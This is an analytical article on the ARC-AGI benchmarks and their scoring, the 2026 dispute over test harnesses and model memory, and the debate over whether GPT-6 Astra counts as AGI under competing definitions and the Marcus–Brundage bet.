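In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, on 100 semi-private puzzles. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples per puzzle, at an estimated $26 a puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples, at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. The second run used 172 times as much computing as the first and scored about 12 points higher.

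Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. GPT-3 had scored 0 percent in 2020, and four years later, after increases in model size and training data, GPT-4o scored 5 percent. He thought those models could only retrieve and apply patterns learned in training, whereas o3 could combine those patterns to solve new puzzles. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he repeated that the test was never meant to determine whether a system was AGI.

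The score is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, OpenAI had trained o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without the training, so nobody knew how much it had contributed to the score. Second, a combination of contest entries that used little computing power could by then score 81 percent on the private set. If a group of specialised programs does about as well as a general model, a high score does little to show which of the two produced it.

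### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but required more steps, such as applying several rules in sequence or treating a shape as a symbol. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. Chollet had expected o3 to score under 30 percent even with a large budget. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports the score of the o3 that OpenAI released, which differed from the preview. The new puzzles were also harder, so the drop can't show how much of o3's earlier score came from training on the old kind.

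Even so, scores rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24 percent of the private puzzles at 20 cents each. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45 percent on the semi-private set at $77 a puzzle, and that a company called Poetiq reached 54 percent at $31 with software built around other firms' models. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 a puzzle, less than ARC Prize had paid its human testers.

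On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced the results of that year's contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams had passed 85 percent on the private set, the target since the contests began. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent, up from 24 percent a year earlier. The entries ran offline, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The 2026 rules guaranteed that prize to the top score even if no one reached the target, so the score is better evidence of progress than the prize is.

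The puzzles were hidden, so none of these systems can have memorised the answers, but they could have learned the type of puzzle. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer might have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this up to millions of times. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, the model will have practised something very like each of them. ARC Prize believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's data files represent each colour by a number, and the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, even though ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

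Small systems provide similar evidence. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. It is a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model and can have learned little except these puzzles. In Chollet's formula, E was supposed to be the few examples given to the test-taker. For a system that has practised on a large number of similar puzzles, E is much larger, and the score does not reflect this.

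### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the puzzles with 135 small video games, which it calls environments. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The public games are only a demonstration, and ARC Prize made the hidden games different so that practicing on the public ones would help less.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In the game code-named cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to beat by luck, and later levels combine what the player has learned with something new. Nothing moves until the player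 acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers, and conventions such as green for "go".

The designers tried to make luck and prior knowledge useless. A player who presses keys at random should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. To check that two games were different, the designers asked whether a single program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

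### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, and it compares every AI score with human play. The human figures come from members of the public in San Francisco. The technical report gives their number as 486, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives it as 458. Each person received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. Chollet, posting as Francois on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that many of the participants were unemployed or underemployed, whereas other AI tests often use people with doctorates.

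The claim of 100 percent means that, for each game, at least two people completed every level. It does not mean that any one person solved all the games, or that a typical person would. On the 25 public games, ARC Prize recorded 342 attempts, and players solved the whole game in 145 of them, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it. Only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest games, and only 2 of 12 solved another.

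Nor could the figure have come out any lower, because ARC Prize revised or dropped games that fewer than two people solved. It tried out 414 candidates to get its 135 games. Suppose only one person in five can solve some game. The chance that ten random testers include at least two who can is

P(at least 2 of 10) = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 62%

so a game that four people in five would fail has a better than even chance of counting as solvable by humans. This doesn't make the filter pointless. It ensures that a person with no training can win each game at first sight, so an AI system that fails can't blame an impossible task. But "humans solve 100%" describes the best players in a group of ten, and readers who see it next to an AI score will probably take it as a description of an average person.

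### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, which stands in for the E in Chollet's formula. For each level, let a be the number of actions the AI system took and h the median number among the people who finished that level. Then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the median person needs 10 actions and a system needs 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. (The formula printed in the report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 percent, but the text gives the maximum as 115 percent.) Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has weight 1 and the last has weight 5. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed, and the final score is the average over all games.

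Here is an invented game in which an AI system finishes four levels out of five.

| Level | Weight | Median person's actions | AI system's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 |

game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4.75 / 15 = 32%

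The system completed 80 percent of the levels and was never more than twice as slow as the median person, but it scores 32 percent. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works.

The rule penalizes people just as heavily. The median covers only those who finished the level, and half of them took at least that many actions. From ARC Prize's records of play, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 accused ARC Prize of something close to p-hacking, which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. momom2 argued that the metric guarantees humans a high score, penalizes anything below it, and makes superhuman play impossible to see. This fairly describes the human 100 percent and the cap, but it does not explain away the early gap between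 people and machines, since the models of March 2026 scored below 1 percent, compared with the estimated 48 percent for the average tester.

The rule has also changed once, in April 2026. Before then, h was the number of actions the second-best player took, and no level could count for more than 100 percent. ARC Prize found that one lucky choice by a strong player could set a baseline that nobody else could meet. The change made the test slightly easier but raised scores by only about half a point, so it accounts for almost none of what followed.

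### From below 1 percent to 99.9

ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private games. OpenAI and several outside groups have published scores on the public games. The two kinds are easy to mix up, so the table lists them separately. The last column refers to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember.

| 2026 | Model | Games | Score | Harness |
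|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 0.5% | Official |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 0.4% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 38.3% | OpenAI's own |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | Standard |
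| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

In the spring, the models could hardly play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 of their games and found that they often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen within six moves that one key turned the container and another poured the paint, but it never connected the two. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they won a level despite misunderstanding how it worked, then carried the misunderstanding into the next level. ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models' limits.

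GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 percent in July was therefore a record, though not an impressive one. OpenAI had presented the model as able to solve open mathematical problems, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous". Claude Opus 5 then scored roughly four times as high.

### The argument over the harness

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, OpenAI blamed much of Sol's poor result on the harness. Sol reasons privately before each move, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and a few short notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest moves.

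OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set the 38.3 percent against Opus 5's 30.2. But OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, and 30.2 must be a semi-private score, since The Decoder describes it as four times the record. Sol had done better on the public games than on the semi-private ones under the official harness. If the two settings had helped in the same proportion on the semi-private games, Sol would have scored about 22 percent there, which is less than Opus 5. (ARC Prize's own documents disagree about which set is harder.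 The technical report says that the semi-private games are, and the current testing policy of ARC Prize says that the public ones are.)

ARC Prize used a plain harness to compare models under the same conditions and to measure the intelligence of the model without that of the engineers around it. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, and then tried these on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses carry human solutions to particular games and do not generalise. That is a good reason to keep them out of an official ranking, but the 97.1 percent also shows that a zero in the plain harness did not mean the model was incapable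 of playing the game.

Another problem with public scores is that anyone can study the public games. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reached 99 percent with two Claude models and 95 percent with Sol. When a game scored below 80, however, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, whereas people in ARC Prize's tests get no second attempt.

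In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet rejected harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as a concession that Sol's official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it used two harnesses and announced that it would report both from then on. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features.

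### Is memory part of the ability?

The gap for Astra was 37 points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows how scores on the two harnesses vary with the model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning it does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
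| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every effort level. When its reasoning was not preserved, its score varied from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. Oddly, it scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning effort, twice its score at low effort. With private reasoning turned off, the model may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, the score under that harness partly reflects where a model reasons.

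That looks like construct-irrelevant variance, since the test is meant to measure how quickly the test-taker learns an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize stresses that people and machines received the same information and instructions. They did, but only the people could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A uniform interface isn't necessarily neutral either. The Decoder suggested that ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface without memory features that Anthropic's already had.

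Memory is arguably part of the ability being tested, because the Standard harness lets a model write down anything, and deciding what will matter later is a skill that a model needs in any job too long to hold in view at once. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to pass under these conditions. Astra developed a compact shorthand for its notes, with entries for the lengths of moving parts and the coordinates of buttons. The Standard harness is also easier to check, because outsiders can read the notes, while the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

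Which score is more useful depends on the claim. The 99.9 percent is better evidence that Astra learns new games as efficiently as people do, because it comes from conditions more like those of the human testers. The 62.7 percent better shows how well a model manages with only its own notes. The choice of harness does not fully explain the progress in 2026, since the official score with no special memory features rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra on the same games.

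The December figures give ARC Prize a practical reason to keep the Standard harness as well. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a provider adapter and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent, so the adapter scores are saturated and barely distinguish the models. In the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3 percent and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8 percent. These large gaps may reflect differences in note-taking more than differences in learning.

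### An expectation that failed

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because even a system that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. This expectation was the main reason to count moves. The two best entries in a 2025 trial contest seemed to support it, since both explored as many moves as they could to find a winning combination.

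With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra, by contrast, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern in which a leading model either fails to understand a game or understands it and plays about as efficiently as a person. Because scores are capped, a system that only just matched the median person on every level would also score 100 percent, so Astra's lead is visible only in the action counts.

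The scoring rule counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason between moves for as long as it likes without lowering its score. Astra's run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The score also leaves out what a model learned before the test. Chollet's formula has a term for this prior knowledge, but the score omits it on the assumption that it is small, because the games are new. ARC Prize warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of invented lookalike games, and outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it needs little experience inside a new game of this kind, but weaker evidence about how much experience it needed in total, which was Chollet's original question.

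ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, although some people said in September that it was. ARC Prize had said at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. The games are small, always respond to the same action in the same way, and have fixed goals, which is true of very little outside games.

### Moving goalposts or measuring a gap

Each time AI systems have beaten a version of ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation has released a harder one and denied that beating the old one showed general intelligence. To a sceptic this looks like moving the goalposts. The foundation replies that the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people, so the tests have to change as that gap closes.

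The record mostly supports ARC Prize. In December 2024, before the second and third versions were out, Chollet wrote in his article on o3 that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to make tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". He also said that ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022. ARC Prize therefore followed a rule it had already published, rather than making up an excuse after a defeat. AI systems have also made the progress on the tests that a fair series should allow. The first version lasted about five years, and on the third, the best score rose from below 1 percent to 99.9 percent in less than six months. Such results would be unlikely if the series were rigged against machines.

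For a long time, designers who follow this rule will probably still find tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models. These tasks show that a gap exists, but not how large or important it is. Near-zero scores on a new version can suggest that AI has lost its earlier progress, when the designers have only chosen tasks it is weak at. Nobody runs a matching series of tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, though such tasks would be just as easy to find.

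The forum post about o3's 3 percent argues that solving ARC-AGI-2 would not make a system AGI, but that failing to solve it shows a system isn't AGI. This argument holds only if nearly every generally intelligent test-taker would pass. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* asks why only two to five people out of nine found the intended solution, and on ARC-AGI-3 the average tester would score about 48 percent. Those people are generally intelligent. A low score can also come from the harness, as Sol's partly did.

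The tasks described as "easy for regular humans" have meanwhile become harder. People took half a minute on the first version's puzzles and five minutes on the second's. A successful attempt at one of the third version's games took about eight minutes, and most attempts at the public games failed. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal says it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require genuinely new ideas, which most people seldom have on demand. If ordinary testers can't solve these tasks in a 90-minute session, ARC-AGI-4 will measure something other than the gap Chollet described in 2024, and the charge of moving the goalposts will be much harder to answer.

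## The claims of September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

ARC Prize would not call GPT-6 Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on its game scores. But when OpenAI launched the model on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said so outright three days later. Neither named a test that Astra had passed, so people then disputed which test to use as much as what the model could do.

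### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman hedged on whether Astra is AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but during it he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The company made no such declaration, as Horne (2026) points out in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

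Brockman had been vaguer still before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". No result for Astra could prove this wrong, since the next model might be the one. It is also a prediction about when people will agree to call a model AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the "era" remark as a historical claim, like saying that the smartphone era began with a phone that lacked most of what phones do now. The historical claim may turn out to be right, but nobody can check it in the week of a launch.

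Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited Astra and promised 400,000 more GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run large models. He had made a similar claim in March, when his benchmark was the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. His September post did not mention that benchmark. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra might in theory build such a company, but that this was "a hypothetical" until somebody did.

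The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He plainly did, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* makes the same point in its title. Huang could still be right, but his post is weak evidence because he had reason to write it whether or not the model was generally intelligent. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had at least as much reason to promote Astra, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

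### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* observes that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compares Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's game onwards.

There was direct evidence on some of these. Astra had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its private reasoning. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of command-line tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The profile is lopsided, since one would not expect a person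 who could solve nearly all of the FrontierMath problems to fail more than a quarter of a set of computer tasks.

For other tests, the Society relied on evidence from earlier models. Its entry for the Turing test is "Prior GPT evidence", presumably because of results such as GPT-4.5's. It gives the same entry for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something its designers cannot explain from how they built it.

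The most impressive achievement of that week also came from another system. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model, more capable than Astra, had found the proof, and Astra had then put it into a form that a computer could check and verified it. Both jobs are hard, but a system that can check a proof may be unable to find one. The Society warns against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of OpenAI's models. Mollick's list for the Metaculus question had the same weakness, but here nobody outside OpenAI could use the stronger model.

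Astra had no results for some of the proposed tests. The Society's list includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra works through software, so it would need a robot to take the test. Whether that counts against it depends on whether general intelligence includes physical skill, and the researchers who proposed these tests never agreed on that. The Society says there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so its comparison could show only how much of the evidence was missing, not that Brockman and Huang were wrong.

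### Ten tasks agreed in advance

One of the tests on the Society's list has an unusual advantage, which is that a sceptic and an optimist wrote it together before they knew the result. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms of a bet on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage had recently left OpenAI, where he advised on readiness for AGI. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds a bettor breaks even when the probability p of success satisfies

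2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 91 percent, so Brundage was very confident. Both agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality.

They describe four of the tasks as ones that ordinary adults might be expected to do, two as needing a human expert, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. The list seems to run in that order. The last column gives the nearest result among Astra's headline scores and the work described at its launch.

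| Task | Human level | Nearest result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, laugh in the right places, explain the characters | Ordinary | None |
| Do the same with a new novel | Ordinary | None |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary | None |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary | Near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3 with its own memory |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Formatted a contract in a demonstration |
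| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Top | None |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Top | None |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Top | Helped improve a result on prime numbers |
| Turn written proofs into a form that software can check | Top | Did so for the Navier–Stokes proof |

Astra has a good case on two of the bet's ten tasks. Even for those two, the evidence matches the task only loosely, because the ARC games are small and wait for the player to move, and the proof task requires success on 20 papers out of 20 from different areas of mathematics. Astra may well be able to follow a novel or write a sound obituary, but the bet requires reliability, which a few good examples would not establish.

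Only six tasks on the list are below the top level, so a system has to do at least two of the last four to reach eight. Even if Astra can do all of the first six and can also turn proofs into checkable form, it still needs a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Nothing published with Astra comes close to the first two. The Navier–Stokes proof might persuade some judges on the third, but Astra did not find it. The bet concerns AI systems in general, so the stronger model could help Brundage win in 2027 without making Huang right about Astra.

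Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". The evidence supports this conclusion, though his example was odd. He had asked GPT-5.6, an older model, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and had to supervise it for three hours.

Failing the list would prove little, however. Hardly anyone who has written a prize-winning screenplay could also formalise a proof, and no one has ever done eight of these things. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the idea of a well-educated adult and includes the screenplay among the things such an adult can do, which Marcus and Brundage never said. A commenter on their post thought that the books, screenplays and discoveries were closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and that the terms favoured Marcus.

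The bet does handle untried tasks better than the Metaculus question does. The judges may count a task that nobody has tried if it would be feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so the lack of a prize contest or an interested developer can't delay the result. But the outcome then depends on what the judges believe a system could do.

### What four definitions make of the same model

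OpenAI's charter has long defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compares this definition with the launch claim, and the two fit badly. To show that Astra met the definition, OpenAI would need to sample paid work, weight it by economic value, and find that the model did better than people on more than half of it without much help. Astra's scores on office automation and, as the next section describes, on paid work fall well short of that. If physical work counts, Astra is even further from meeting the definition. Bauschard, who calls Astra "proto-AGI", likewise finds no evidence that it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

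Halperin would instead look for an economic effect in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so real rates should rise. His rule of thumb is that they rise one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Some AI executives talk about growth of 10 percent a year, which would mean real rates near 10 percent, but rates have not risen to anything like that level. However, this test measures what investors expect. A machine as capable as an average office worker could exist for some time before it changed the growth rate of a whole economy, and real rates also move for other reasons, such as central bank policy.

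In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme that separates how many things a system can do from how well it does them. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled adult. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top tenth, and a "virtuoso" one the top hundredth, while a "superhuman" one beats everyone. They rate narrow and general systems separately, and a general system gets a rating only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. They already classed ChatGPT as an emerging AGI, so under this scheme the question is which level Astra has reached. Its mathematics is far above the competent level, but the headline benchmarks cover too few tasks to establish its overall level.

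Dan Hendrycks and colleagues offered another definition in 2025, under which an AGI matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and weighted them equally. These included reading and writing, mathematics, visual processing and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored under 60 percent. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

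That gap is relevant to Astra because developers have worked around it by having models write notes to themselves or carry a long record of the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide a missing ability. But Brockman told Stratechery that what matters is whether a system learns from the user and adapts, and that it is a detail whether it remembers through changes to the model itself or through a scratchpad. He added that simple note-taking had gone "unreasonably far". The same disagreement lay behind ARC Prize's two harnesses. Someone choosing an assistant for a week's work has good reason to side with Brockman, since well-kept notes would be enough. But notes have to be found and reread, and a skill that takes a person a year of practice may not fit into notes at all.

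Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities and, as Bauschard explains, reasonable consistency across them. A system that performs at Nobel level in one setting and is helpless in another would not qualify. Hassabis has also suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it arrives at general relativity. This test would thoroughly address contamination, but nearly every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed it.

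These definitions differ partly in which abilities they list, but the rule for combining those abilities can matter just as much. A hypothetical system might equal or beat an educated adult at seven of ten abilities and entirely lack the other three.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Most abilities, as in DeepMind's levels | General |
| Average of all ten, as in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues | 70% of the way |
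| At least eight of ten, the pass mark of Marcus and Brundage | Not general |
| All ten, as Hassabis requires | Not general |

Two people could agree on every fact about GPT-6 Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if one requires all ten abilities and the other takes the average across them. Which rule is sensible depends on the use. A system that lacks one ability can't do a job that needs all ten, however strong it is at the others. The average is more informative for forecasting how many jobs AI will affect.

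### Did generality arrive earlier?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks Brockman and Huang are declaring AGI several years late. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived with language models. He explains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, much as they are in DeepMind's scheme. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely hold a conversation, but they were general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks they hadn't been trained for.

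Agüera y Arcas attributes this to the unusual nature of predicting the next word. To predict the end of a sentence about a chess game or a divorce, a model needs to know grammar and something about chess or divorce, so training on that single task forces it to acquire many abilities. One objection is that language and thought are separable in people, since some patients who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. He accepts this about people but says that language models have no such clean division.

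This is a good argument that the models are general in a way that a calculator is not. But if a model that could barely write a coherent page was already AGI, calling a system AGI no longer implies that it can do a job or run a laboratory, which is what investors and governments want to know when they ask about AGI.

The four San Diego scholars whom Johnson described made a stronger claim in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, that AI has human-level intelligence and the evidence for this is clear. They argued that general intelligence does not require a system to be perfect, know everything, resemble a human or surpass one, because no person meets all those conditions. They would judge a machine's intelligence as people judge one another's, by what it says and does.

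Many critics do ask more of machines than of people, as the ten tasks show. But we can judge people's wider abilities from a sample of their behaviour because human abilities are correlated. Astra's results on hard mathematics and ordinary computer work show that this inference is less safe for a model. Hassabis's demand for consistency is partly a way to make the inference safe again.

Other researchers say something basic is still missing. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power for a simple query. It would be more compact than people, and would learn and reason better than they do after reading less. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, and by that definition Astra's training counts heavily against it. Bach's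 standard is a demanding one for human-level intelligence, though, because it requires a machine to learn better than people do from less material.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, said after using Astra that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. He presumably meant only the tasks he had given it, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be a human-level intelligence by almost any definition. His objection is then mainly about creativity. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, similarly sees invention as the main remaining gap, according to Bauschard.

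### Chess and the AI effect

Defenders of the September claims reply to such objections that critics always find something missing. People tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Researchers call this the AI effect, and chess is the usual example. For much of the twentieth century, many people regarded playing chess well as a mark of real thought. Soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, people came to see chess as just calculation.

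People had a good reason to change their minds about chess as a test of intelligence, even though doing so looks like bad faith. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess, showed that he was wrong. A win at chess had seemed to be evidence of general intelligence because people could not imagine another way to get one. Once they knew of another way, a win became much weaker evidence, and nobody had to change their idea of intelligence to accept that.

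A critic who uses this defence must be able to say what the machine did instead. That was easy with Deep Blue, but it is much harder with a language model, because the same system can talk about any subject, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Saying that it "only" predicts words does not identify a shortcut the way pointing to Deep Blue's search did. A critic should also be willing to name the next test before a machine takes it.

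### Who moved the bar in 2026

By that standard, the main critics of the September claims behaved well. Marcus answered Huang with a very demanding list of ten tasks that he and Brundage had agreed on in 2024, well before Astra. Most of the tasks came from Marcus's earlier essays. He and Brundage have since amended the list twice. One amendment required the obituaries to match those in the *New York Times*, which if anything made that task harder, and the other made the proof task easier. ARC Prize had also said before Astra existed that a perfect score on its games would not prove AGI.

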